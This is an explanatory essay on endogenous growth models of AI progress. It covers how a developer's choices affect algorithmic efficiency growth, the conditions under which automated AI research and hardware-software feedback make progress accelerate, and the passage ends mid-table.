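# Endogenous growth models of AI development: when developers' choices change the growth rate

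## What it means for a developer to affect the growth rate

In endogenous growth models, technical progress comes from decisions that people and firms make, such as how many researchers to hire. Economists developed these models to explain why living standards keep rising. In the past decade, some economists have applied the same equations to AI, because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI.

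Suppose a company that builds large AI models (a developer) must decide whether to train its next model now or in a year. Training methods keep improving, so a model of the same quality will need less computing power next year. If methods improve threefold over the year and chip prices don't change, a training run that costs $900 million today will cost $300 million. The developer can then weigh the $600 million saving against a year without the new model.

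The threefold improvement in methods depends partly on what the developer does, because a large developer produces some of it with its own researchers, experiments and models that help write their successors' code. If it holds back the new model, its researchers spend the year working with a weaker model, and methods might improve by a factor of 2.5 instead. The run would then cost $360 million. If the developer instead uses the idle chips for experiments, the factor might be 3.5 and the cost about $257 million. These numbers are invented, but for any large developer the gain from waiting depends on the speed of progress, which in turn depends on whether and how the developer waits.

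Reflexivity occurs when a developer's choice changes the growth rate on which the choice depends. A modeller who accounts for this has to solve for the growth rate and the best choice together, rather than looking up the growth rate first and then working out the best choice.

A developer's effect on the growth rate depends on its size and can be measured using an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. Suppose that all developers draw on a common pool of methods, that one developer supplies a quarter of the research effort behind it, and that the elasticity of the speed of progress to total effort is 0.5. If this developer raises its own effort by one per cent, total effort rises by 0.25 per cent and progress speeds up by 0.125 per cent. If a start-up that supplies a thousandth of the effort does the same, progress speeds up by only 0.0005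 per cent, so the start-up can treat the speed of progress as outside its control.

### Where progress comes from in growth theory

According to Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, when Romer began to work on growth in the early 1980s, economists conventionally held that nothing else in the economy could influence productivity growth. Solow (1956) had established this approach in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. In his model, adding machines alone brings diminishing returns, so lasting growth needs technical progress. That progress is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the model at a rate nobody in the model chooses.

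Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, made technological progress depend on choices within the model. Firms look for new ideas because they expect to profit from them, and ideas are "nonrival", which means that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Aghion and Howitt (1992), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, added that each innovation displaces the last one and takes over its profits, so firms do less research now when they expect more research later.

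In Romer's equation, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research, so growth should have sped up greatly as industrialised countries put more people into research. Jones showed in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that it did not. He changed the equation so that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Under this semi-endogenous growth, research still produces growth, but growth lasts only if research effort keeps growing, which in his model depends on population growth. Later evidence supports the idea that research gets harder. In his 2019 review, Jones reports work by Nicholas Bloom and others on semiconductors, farming, medicine and individual firms, in which the growth obtained per unit of research typically fell by about 5 per cent a year.

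This is now mainstream in the field. Romer shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2018. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2025) announced that half of that year's prize would go to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, for identifying what sustained growth requires, and the other half jointly to Aghion and Howitt, for their theory of creative destruction.

None of these models contains reflexivity in the sense needed here, although in three of the four, people bring about progress. In Romer's model, the growth rate depends on the total amount of research. But as Jones explains in his review, each researcher is small and takes the future path of technology as given. Each therefore makes decisions about research as if technological progress were exogenous, as in Solow's model. Romer needed this assumption to deal with spillovers, the benefits that others receive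 from one firm's research without paying for it.

The firms in Aghion and Howitt's model are closer to an AI developer in that they anticipate future research, specifically the innovation that will end their profits. But they ignore the profits that their own innovation destroys, which is called business stealing. Spillovers tend to make growth too slow and business stealing can make it too fast. Without government intervention, growth may therefore be slower or faster than a planner (an imagined decision-maker who counts the benefits and harms to everyone) would choose.

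A leading AI developer does not fit the assumption of smallness. It may account for a noticeable part of all research in its field. It can also keep its methods secret for a time, so that part of the technology it builds on is its own. The example above, which assumes a common pool, then understates its influence. Its products are also tools for its own research, so its product decisions affect the speed of research.

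If Jones's correction is right, no developer could change the long-run growth rate, whatever it spent. In Romer's equation, a permanent increase in research makes technology grow faster forever, which economists call a growth effect. In the semi-endogenous version, the same increase speeds up growth for a while before it falls back to its old rate. Technology ends up permanently higher than it would have been, which is a level effect. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model of this kind, in which long-run growth comes from population growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect long-run levels.

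This objection is weaker than it looks for a developer planning two or three years ahead, because growth does respond to research over that period. The long-run result also assumes that the researchers are people, and a company cannot raise the birth rate. Once AI systems do the research, however, a company can add researchers by buying chips and improving its software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that recent modellers measure AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI systems use it. Better methods then increase the supply of research labour, which in turn produces better methods. Whether this loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas depends on parameter values that the semi-endogenous equation does not specify.

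### Growth rates, efficiency and computing power

A quantity's growth rate is its increase over some period divided by its level. Growth is exponential when this rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes equally long. Growth is explosive when the rate keeps rising fast enough that, in the equations, the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. The difference is easiest to see by adding up the time that successive doublings take, starting in each case with one of twelve months.

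| Time taken by successive doublings | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Date at which the quantity becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 … months (exponential) | 120 months | 240 months | never |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 … months | 35 months | 43 months | never |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … months (explosive) | just under 24 months | just under 24 months | 24 months |

Ord thinks modellers have neglected the class of growth in the middle row. Growth of this kind eventually outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date, because the sum of the doubling times increases without limit. The usual equations for AI progress exclude it because they go directly from exponential to explosive growth. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out will intervene first, so the useful question is how far the curve describes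 events before that happens.

"Self-sustaining acceleration" is a useful term here because it makes no claim about infinity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a growth rate that rises as technology advances while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. Both the second and third rows would qualify if outside inputs stayed fixed. "Recursive self-improvement" is more familiar but less useful, because people use it to mean very different things. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham gave it up as a technical term in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, pointing out that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to growth faster than exponential or to research without humans.

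In most of these models, the quantity that grows is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability. It doubles when the computing power needed halves. As a simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better methods cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

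Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. A modeller who tracks it learns how few resources developers need to reproduce a given ability and how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support, but does not learn about abilities that no system has yet. Ord calls the result a model of a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making systems more intelligent.

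A developer uses computing power to train the models it will release, to run experiments that test new methods, and to run finished models (inference). Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. Inference can answer customers or write code for the developer's own researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think that developers probably still spend much less on inference for their own researchers than on salaries and experiments, though they found no public figures that would settle it.

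Serving customers and running experiments compete for the same chips. A developer that uses more chips to test new methods this month has fewer left to earn revenue. The developer therefore affects the growth rate when it divides its data centres between the two, even if it makes no separate decision about research.

### How the tools reached AI

The idea that machines might speed up their own improvement is older than modern endogenous growth theory. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later described such loops with differential equations, in work that Ord calls little known. Economists came to the subject separately. Cunningham and colleagues trace their field to a 2017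 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions for AI automation to make economic growth accelerate or even explode, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 report, an early formal model of rapid AI progress built around computing power. In 2025 Davidson, working with Daniel Eth and with Thomas Houlden, asked whether automated research could set off an explosion in software and how large it would be, while Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether a shortage of computing power would prevent one. In April 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek followed with a general theory of several technologies that improve one another. In these models, contrary to Good's claim, even fully automated research need not produce an explosion if ideas get harder to find fast enough or some input runs short.

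### What a modeller has to do

To answer the developer's question, a modeller first writes the law of motion, the equation that gives the speed of progress from current technology and current research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing power for experiments. The modeller then adds other feedback loops, such as better models earning revenue that buys more chips, and the bottlenecks that may limit them, such as experiments that need computing power however clever the researchers are. Finally, the modeller estimates how strong each link is. Whitfill and Cunningham, in their note for METR, are least certain about how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up the improvement of methods.

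The modeller can solve for what the developer should do only after that. It is best to start with a single developer that chooses how much to invest and when to train, maximising its payoff over a future that its own choices change. Once rivals are added, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, because their research may help it through spillovers and their products may take its customers. A solution is then a set of choices, one per developer, that no developer would want to change on its own.

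Most published models do only part of this. Ord studies the shape of the law of motion. Cunningham and colleagues go through the first three tasks, though they describe their estimates as very rough. Output in their model can represent the revenue of a single AI firm instead of a whole economy, but a fixed rule turns that revenue into more chips and data, and no one in the model decides anything. They list "Endogenizing the decision to automate AI R&D" as future work.

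Studies of the wider economy have a similar gap. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews how growth would respond if machines took over production, research or both. It first treats the arrival of advanced AI as given, then shows that it could also arise within the model, because rising wages eventually make it profitable to build machines that replace workers even if the machines get no cheaper. Making automation a choice inside the model is a real step beyond Solow, but that choice responds to wages across the economy and leaves out the developer whose own research sets the pace of AI progress.

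## Writing the equation for progress

Most recent models of AI progress take their law of motion from Jones's correction to Romer. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it is:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed of progress, or how much A gains per month. The constant δ (delta) converts research effort into progress, and a modeller sets it so that the equation reproduces today's speed. The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research done at the same time doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it increases progress by only 41 per cent, because some researchers try the same ideas and all of them have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

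The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to ideas, or "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a given research effort produces the same growth rate however advanced the technology is. If β is 1, each doubling of A, the level of technology, halves that growth rate.

Past discoveries can still help later researchers when β is positive. If β is between zero and one, researchers with better methods add more to A each month than their predecessors did, but not enough to keep the percentage gain constant. The absolute gain shrinks only when β is above one. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, writes the exponent on A as φ (phi), which equals 1 − β, so comparing papers requires converting between the two.

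The value of β also depends on how the modeller measures A. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength based on the odds of winning, so that strength has risen exponentially. The growth rate is therefore constant when progress is measured by playing strength, but falling when it is measured by Elo. Algorithmic efficiency largely avoids this problem, because "half the computing power" means the same thing at every level. A model of intelligence itself would need an agreed scale for its β to be meaningful.

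### When research effort comes from outside

Suppose first that R does not depend on A, as when people do all the research. In Romer's case β is zero, so the growth rate is δ × R^λ, and more research has a growth effect. Jones points out that with a growing population, the growth rate itself would rise exponentially.

Jones objected that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s without any matching rise in productivity growth. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998) describes the same pattern across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After the Second World War, larger markets led to more research, but growth rates stagnated or fell.

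With a positive β, a modeller can find the long-run growth rate without solving the whole equation. Growth in R pushes g up at λ times the growth rate of R. Growth in A pulls g down at β times g. The two balance when:

g = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

g falls when it is above this value and rises when it is below it. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If research effort stops growing, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

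If λ = 1 and β = 1.25, the return to research is 0.8, and developers must increase research effort about 3.7-fold every year to keep efficiency doubling every eight months. If they then raise effort to twice that trend and keep it there, the doubling time drops at once to four months. But because efficiency (A) is now ahead of its old path, ideas become harder to find sooner, and the doubling time rises to almost seven months after one year and 7.7 months after two. Efficiency ends up 1.74 times as high as it would have been (2 to the power 0.8) and stays that far ahead, which is a level effect. A developer that planned on four-month doublings would be badly wrong within a year.

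The extra speed fades faster when technology grows faster. Once the excess is small, it shrinks at roughly β times the normal growth rate. In an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, the excess would have a half-life of about 28 years with the same β, so an economist could treat the faster growth as permanent for many purposes. With eight-month doublings, the half-life is about six months, so an AI developer can't ignore the fading, although the developer receives most of the 74 per cent gain within two years.

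Growth can also move in cycles instead of settling smoothly. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* describes a model in which a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to find that innovation collapses. The stock then shrinks, which makes ideas easier to find again, and the cycle repeats. Such cycles seem less of a concern for algorithms, since developers rarely lose a training method.

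Other economists explain the same evidence without giving up permanent growth effects. In models by Young and others, a larger population works on more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and growth does not speed up. If a larger fraction of people move into research, however, each product gets more researchers and growth rises permanently. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population and β is zero within each product line. If products multiply more slowly than people, growth accelerates as in Romer's case. If they multiply faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth alone. He adds that only parameter estimates could show which class of model best describes the economy. A modeller who wanted a permanent growth effect for AI would have to show that new lines of research open up at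 exactly the rate required, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

### One developer's influence

In the law of motion, the elasticity of the speed of progress to total research effort is λ. If a developer supplies a share s of that effort and raises its own by 10 per cent while its rivals leave theirs unchanged, total effort rises by 10 per cent times s, and therefore:

rise in the speed of progress ≈ 10 per cent × λ × s

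With s = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, a 10 per cent increase in the developer's research speeds up progress by 1.5 per cent. If efficiency would otherwise triple over a year, it now rises about 3.05-fold. A developer that put off a $900 million training run for a year would then pay $295 million instead of $300 million. That difference will rarely change the decision to wait, so the developer can take the growth rate as given when it considers a research change of this size.

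A developer can't assume that progress will continue at the same rate if it is thinking of stopping its research altogether. Total effort would fall by 30 per cent and progress would slow by about 16 per cent. The approximation is too rough for changes this large, so the 16 per cent comes from computing 0.7 to the power 0.5 directly. Efficiency would then rise 2.5-fold over the year, and the delayed run would cost about $360 million. A developer that assumed a threefold improvement would underestimate the cost by $60 million.

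To decide whether a developer can treat growth as outside its control, the modeller should work out how the proposed decision changes the growth rate, solve the decision again with the new rate, and see whether the best choice changes. If it does not, the developer can treat growth as outside its control. The developer's share of research is not enough to decide this on its own. A start-up with a thousandth of all research effort meets the condition, because even shutting down would change growth too little to alter its best choice.

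The formula gives the immediate effect. When β is positive and research effort is set outside the model, the extra speed fades, leaving A higher by about 10 per cent × s × λ/β. The formula assumes a common pool of methods and no reaction from rivals. If rivals do less research because they can copy the developer's results, the developer's true influence is smaller than the formula implies.

### When AI does the research

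Once AI systems do the research, R depends on A. In the simplest version, which Ord sets out, they do all of it, and AI labour equals K × A, where K is the computing power that developers devote to that labour. This assumes that running AI systems becomes more efficient as fast as training them does. Cunningham and colleagues give the two kinds of efficiency separate equations in an appendix.

Putting K × A in place of R gives:

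dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A to the power (λ − β). If developers add no more chips, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, stays exponential when the two are equal and slows when λ is smaller. In Romer's case, where β is zero, any positive λ would make progress accelerate. The evidence that ideas get harder to find therefore matters much more here than it did for human research.

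When λ is 1, each doubling of A requires 2^β times as much work as the last, but twice as much AI labour is available to do it. With β = 0.8, the work rises 1.74-fold and the labour twofold, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. With β = 1.25, the work rises 2.38-fold, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months.

| β (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
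|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 2.3 months | 46 months | about 62 months |
| 1 | 1 | 8 months | 80 months | no finite total |
| 1.25 | 1.19 | 38 months | 197 months | no finite total |

Even in the accelerating row, each improvement takes more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the more general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time while improvements get harder, provided that the amount of work people and machines can do in a given time rises faster than the work required. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not by itself rule out acceleration.

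The rows would be hard to tell apart in early data. The second doubling takes about seven months in the first row and nine and a half in the last, a gap that uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency could easily hide. The tenth doubling takes ten weeks in the first row and more than three years in the last.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research inputs double. Progress accelerates if r is above one. In the notation used here, r is λ/β, the return to research, so it is 1.25 in the table's first row and 0.8 in its last. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.2 in the first row. Both versions of r are above one when λ is greater than β, but using one author's value in the other's equation would give the wrong speed.

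The 62 months in the table is not a forecast of when A becomes infinite, because the equation treats feedback as instantaneous, whereas developers need time to design, train and deploy a successor. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that A cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In the first row, efficiency doubles fifteen times in 54 months, a rise of more than 30,000-fold, and the next doubling would have to take a single month. Suppose that developers can't produce a new generation in less than a month and that each generation at most doubles efficiency. From then on growth is exponential, with a doubling every month at best, which is still very fast but is no longer described by the equation. Ord expects this phase to end as A approaches some ceiling.

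Feedback also changes how much one developer matters. Suppose again that a developer with 30 per cent of the effort, now in the form of chips running AI researchers, expands by 10 per cent, so that K rises permanently by 3 per cent. With λ = 1, progress at any given level of A becomes 3 per cent faster. If β is 0.8, every later milestone arrives about 3 per cent sooner, and the 62 months become 60. Yet after four years, efficiency is about 74 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain over the same period is about 13 per cent if β is 1 and less than 7 per cent if β is 1.25. A developer with the same share, making the same decision, may therefore be able to ignore its own influence when progress is slowing but not when progress feeds on itself.

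In the slowing case, the developer's choices still have only a level effect, but a larger one. When people did the research, a 3 per cent increase in effort eventually raised A by 3 per cent times λ/β, or 2.4 per cent with these parameters. When AI does it, λ/(β − λ) replaces λ/β, and the same increase eventually raises A by close to 13 per cent. The gain is larger because each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, which then makes a further, smaller improvement, with a finite total.

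### Why self-improvement does not guarantee acceleration

The condition that λ must exceed β assumes that AI does all the research and that AI labour rises one for one with efficiency. The baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues drops both assumptions. Better algorithms raise AI capabilities, and capabilities speed up the improvement of algorithms, alongside human researchers. With training compute and human labour fixed, progress in efficiency accelerates if:

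direct effect of A on its own progress + (effect of capability on progress × effect of A on capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The direct effect is 1 − β, from the law of motion, so growth accelerates when the effect through capability is greater than β. If β is 0.8, the direct effect is 0.2. Suppose that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up progress by 1.2 per cent. The effect through capability is then 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The two effects sum to 0.8, which is less than 1, so growth slows. If the second elasticity were 1.8, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. Loops through chips and revenue add further terms, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition that includes them.

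Good inferred an intelligence explosion from the premise that a machine can design a better machine. That premise implies only that the path through capability is greater than zero, but an explosion requires the whole sum to exceed one. In the last row of the table, AI systems improve their successors forever without human help, yet each doubling takes longer than the one before. Ordinary technologies contain such loops too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips.

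A feedback loop keeps inputs growing at a constant rate only if output grows in proportion to inputs. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and people reinvest a tenth of the output. Inputs then grow by 2 units, or 1 per cent. Once inputs reach 400, growing by another 1 per cent takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40. If output has reached only 35, inputs still grow, but by less than 0.9 per cent.

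Good's explosion could still happen. He was thinking of machines that become more intelligent, which a model of efficiency leaves out. But his conclusion needs evidence about the strength of the loop, and his argument includes none, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

Full automation of AI research is not sufficient for acceleration, though it is often treated as if it were, so Cunningham and colleagues separate the two. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Reaching that point may greatly increase research effort, but it does not change β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, progress in a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips keeps slowing, even if it is fast at first. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish automation's initial speed-up from any later acceleration.

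Progress can also accelerate without full automation. Suppose that 1 per cent more AI labour raises total research effort by 0.5 per cent, with human researchers accounting for the rest. If λ is 1, β is 0.4 and AI labour rises in proportion to A, the path through capability is 0.5, which exceeds β, so progress accelerates with a constant number of people. This lasts only as long as AI labour can keep adding to research effort at the same rate without more human help.

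Modellers can also mistake a temporary spurt for a lasting one. The elasticities in the condition describe one moment and can change. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of two processes whose compute requirements add up, where AI helps to improve only one of them. If both need the same amount of compute at first, cutting one's requirement a hundredfold reduces the total by just under half. Further improvements to that process can never more than double overall efficiency from its starting level. Gains are also limited when efficiency is already near a ceiling. If the low-level programs that run calculations on chips already achieve 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, they can improve only by another factor of two. In either case, a developer could measure rapid, accelerating gains shortly before they end.

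Human history contains a much longer spurt. More people produced more ideas, and better technology fed more people, so R rose with A long before there were computers. According to figures from Davidson and colleagues, world population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. Someone fitting the equation to those figures in 1960 would have predicted still shorter doublings. Population growth has slowed since, though technology has kept improving, because richer families chose to have fewer children. Their choice weakened the link from technology to the number of potential researchers, and nothing in the earlier doubling times indicated that this would happen.

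## Adding feedback through chips and revenue

In the models so far, AI systems improve AI methods while the stock of chips stays fixed. But AI also helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI systems that do research. Developers also spend revenue from selling their AI systems on more chips. A modeller who leaves out these links will underestimate the feedback and may predict a slowdown where growth would accelerate.

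In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that automating AI research would be enough, because the automated engineers would then solve whatever problems still stood in the way of automating everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, tested this claim with a model in which AI labour has three components:

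AI labour = software × hardware quality × number of chips

AI labour is the product of software (algorithmic efficiency), hardware quality (the number of calculations each chip can do) and the number of chips, so doubling all three raises it eightfold. Research improves software and hardware quality, while the economy's output pays for the chips. With the model's parameter values, automating all software research leaves growth on the border between slowing and accelerating, so a little automation elsewhere can make it accelerate.

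In their 2026 general theory, Davidson and colleagues separate two feedback channels. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

### Two technologies that improve each other

Suppose that software and hardware each follow the law of motion, with diminishing returns β_S and β_H, and that each also speeds up research on the other. Let a be the percentage by which software progress speeds up when hardware is 1 per cent better, and let b be the same effect of software on hardware progress. Economists call these effects spillovers too, although here the benefit passes between technologies instead of between firms. Growth becomes explosive when:

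a × b > β_S × β_H

Following one improvement around the loop shows why. A 1 per cent gain in hardware eventually raises software by a/β_S per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in software eventually raises hardware by b/β_H per cent. With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the first 1 per cent gain in hardware raises software by 0.4 per cent, which raises hardware by a further 1.2 per cent. Each trip around the loop starts with a larger gain than the last, so growth accelerates, although neither technology could accelerate alone. If b were 0.4, the further gain in hardware would be only 0.8 per cent, and the gains would shrink with each trip.

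The same rule applies when one of the two is a stock of machines. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, including some used in research. Davidson and colleagues give values for an economy without AI. Research depends only weakly on machines, with an elasticity of 0.1, and a 1 per cent rise in technology raises output by 1 per cent, so the product of the spillovers is 0.1. Diminishing returns are 3.4 for technology and 0.6 for machines, so their product is 2.04. The feedback is about a twentieth of the level required for an explosion.

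Automation strengthens this feedback because an economy can produce chips at will, but not the workers they replace. Labour is the largest input in most industries and research fields, so each task that passes from people to AI shifts some of labour's weight to chips, whose supply grows with output.

With more than two technologies, a modeller puts all the effects into a square matrix and computes its largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself, and growth is explosive when this value exceeds one.

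### Adding up the automated shares

AI labour can work in four places in the software-hardware model: in producing ordinary goods and services, in software research, in hardware research and in general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. In each place, AI does a share f of the tasks. An extra 1 per cent of AI labour then has the same effect there as an extra f per cent of all labour. If the duplication parameter λ is 1, growth is explosive when:

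f_output + f_software/β_software + f_hardware/β_hardware + f_general/(0.6 × β_general) > 1

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. If λ is not 1, the modeller multiplies each of the three research terms by the λ of its field.

Suppose that AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Software eventually improves by f_software/β_software per cent, and hardware quality by f_hardware/β_hardware per cent. Output also rises, because AI does some of the work of production and because general research makes all production more efficient. The extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again, so the general research term is divided by 0.6. The same multiplier applies to direct production, but labour's share of 0.6 cancels it. Spending on chips is a fixed fraction of output, so the number of chips rises in proportion to output. The total rise in AI labour is the sum of the gains in software, hardware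 quality and chips. If that total is more than the original 1 per cent, each rise in AI labour leads to a larger one.

For software and hardware alone, the sum is the product rule rearranged. Better software adds to the AI labour that works on software, so automation reduces the effective diminishing returns in software from β_S to β_S − f_S, and likewise in hardware from β_H to β_H − f_H. The spillovers between the two fields are f_S and f_H. If AI does 17 per cent of the research in each field, the product of the spillovers (0.17 × 0.17 = 0.029) is slightly larger than the product of the remaining diminishing returns (0.83 × 0.03 = 0.025), so growth is barely explosive.

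Davidson and colleagues take their parameter values from historical studies of research productivity. The values differ enormously between fields.

| Where AI works | β | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Weight of the automated share in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | none | none | 1 |
| Software research | about 1 | 2 times | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
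| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 0.54 |

Each threshold is one divided by the total weight of the areas where AI works. If AI does the same share of the work everywhere, the weights add up to 7.54, and the sum passes one when AI does 13 per cent of the work. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the weights add up to 6 and the threshold is 17 per cent. For hardware research alone, it is 20 per cent. Software research has a weight of 1, so even full automation there only brings the sum to one.

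In the model, AI does 20 per cent of hardware research when a fifth of chip companies' spending on research labour goes to AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that if managers keep costs as low as they can, the elasticity of research to an input equals that input's share of spending. AI might write a fifth of the companies' code long before it reaches that share of spending, if it does so cheaply.

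Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean that growth is fast. If AI does 14 per cent of the work everywhere, the sum is about 1.06. In a model with one technology and the same strength of feedback, the tenth doubling would still take 72 per cent as long as the first. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest that the historical loop from better farming to more people and better tractors may have met the condition, since meeting it only means that an economy is on track for an explosion, not that it is already growing fast.

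### How much depends on hardware research

Hardware research has two-thirds of the total weight because of a single parameter, its β of 0.2. Davidson and colleagues base this value on Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. That number grew very fast compared with the growth of research effort, and they see no sign in the data that diminishing returns have worsened. But this evidence covers only one kind of improvement over one period. If chip designers approach physical limits, β will rise, perhaps quickly.

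The next table recalculates the thresholds for higher values, with everything else unchanged.

| β for hardware | Same share everywhere | Software and hardware research only | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | cannot reach it |

If hardware ideas were as hard to find as ideas in the rest of the economy (the last row), AI would have to do 35 per cent of all work instead of 13. That would be much harder to reach, because it includes work in shops, hospitals and building sites. The threshold for research in software and hardware would more than quadruple. Claims that a small amount of automation in the technology sector would set off an explosion therefore depend heavily on Moore's law continuing to respond to research as it did in the past.

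The value for software is uncertain too, so "at the edge" describes the middle of a wide range. Davidson and colleagues round the value to 1 from two estimates of the return to research, 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. At the lower figure, even full automation of software research is enough only with help from other fields, while at the higher figure 77 per cent automation is enough on its own. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), find that estimates for several branches of AI also fall on both sides of 1 and rest on weak data.

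The large weight on hardware also matters for reflexivity, because chip companies do much of the hardware research. An AI developer influences that research mainly by selling those companies better models. Its rivals can then buy the improved chips too. The developer may therefore speed up AI progress considerably but keep only part of the benefit.

### The six-year simulation

The condition gives no dates, so Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in the other sectors, and the solution to the equations reaches infinity within six years.

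With the values above, software research contributes 1 to the sum in this scenario and the other sectors contribute 0.33, of which hardware research accounts for 0.25. The total of 1.33 is clearly above the threshold of one. It stays above one even if β for hardware is 3.1, because software alone contributes 1 and the other sectors add to that. If the software return is only 0.825, however, the total falls below one when β for hardware is above about 0.5.

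The date depends on more than the total, because the 2025 version of the model leaves out the time needed to build things and the extra cost of expanding quickly. It also gives each use a fixed fraction of output rather than a chosen one, and assumes that plenty of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. The 2026 paper relaxes this last assumption and finds that the result still holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

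Time to build matters most for a loop that runs through chips. A developer can start using a better training method within weeks, but a better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed before it can run any AI researchers. Unless these steps can keep getting shorter, Ord's result on generation time rules out growth to infinity by a finite date. Suppose, for a rough illustration, that the whole loop takes two years and has a strength of 1.33. If the first trip around the loop doubles AI labour, the second raises it 2.5-fold and the third 3.4-fold. After six years there is 17 times as much AI labour as at the start. This accelerating growth would change the industry, but AI labour would still be far from infinite.

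The six-year result is therefore best read as describing a world without delays. To estimate a date for a real developer, a modeller should give each loop its own delay. In the first year or two, most of the feedback will then come from software, and chips will add to it later.

### When output is one firm's revenue

Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loops to their model of capabilities and algorithms. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power and produces more data. They again assume that investment keeps pace with output, so 1 per cent more output increases the amount of each kind of computing power and of data added every year by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates when the combined strength of three channels exceeds one.

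The table continues the earlier example, in which β was 0.8, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raised capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability sped up progress by 1.2 per cent. Suppose also that 1 per cent more capability raises output by 0.4 per cent, that 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research compute speeds up progress by 0.4 per cent. Data has no effect in this example, and all the numbers are invented.

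| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
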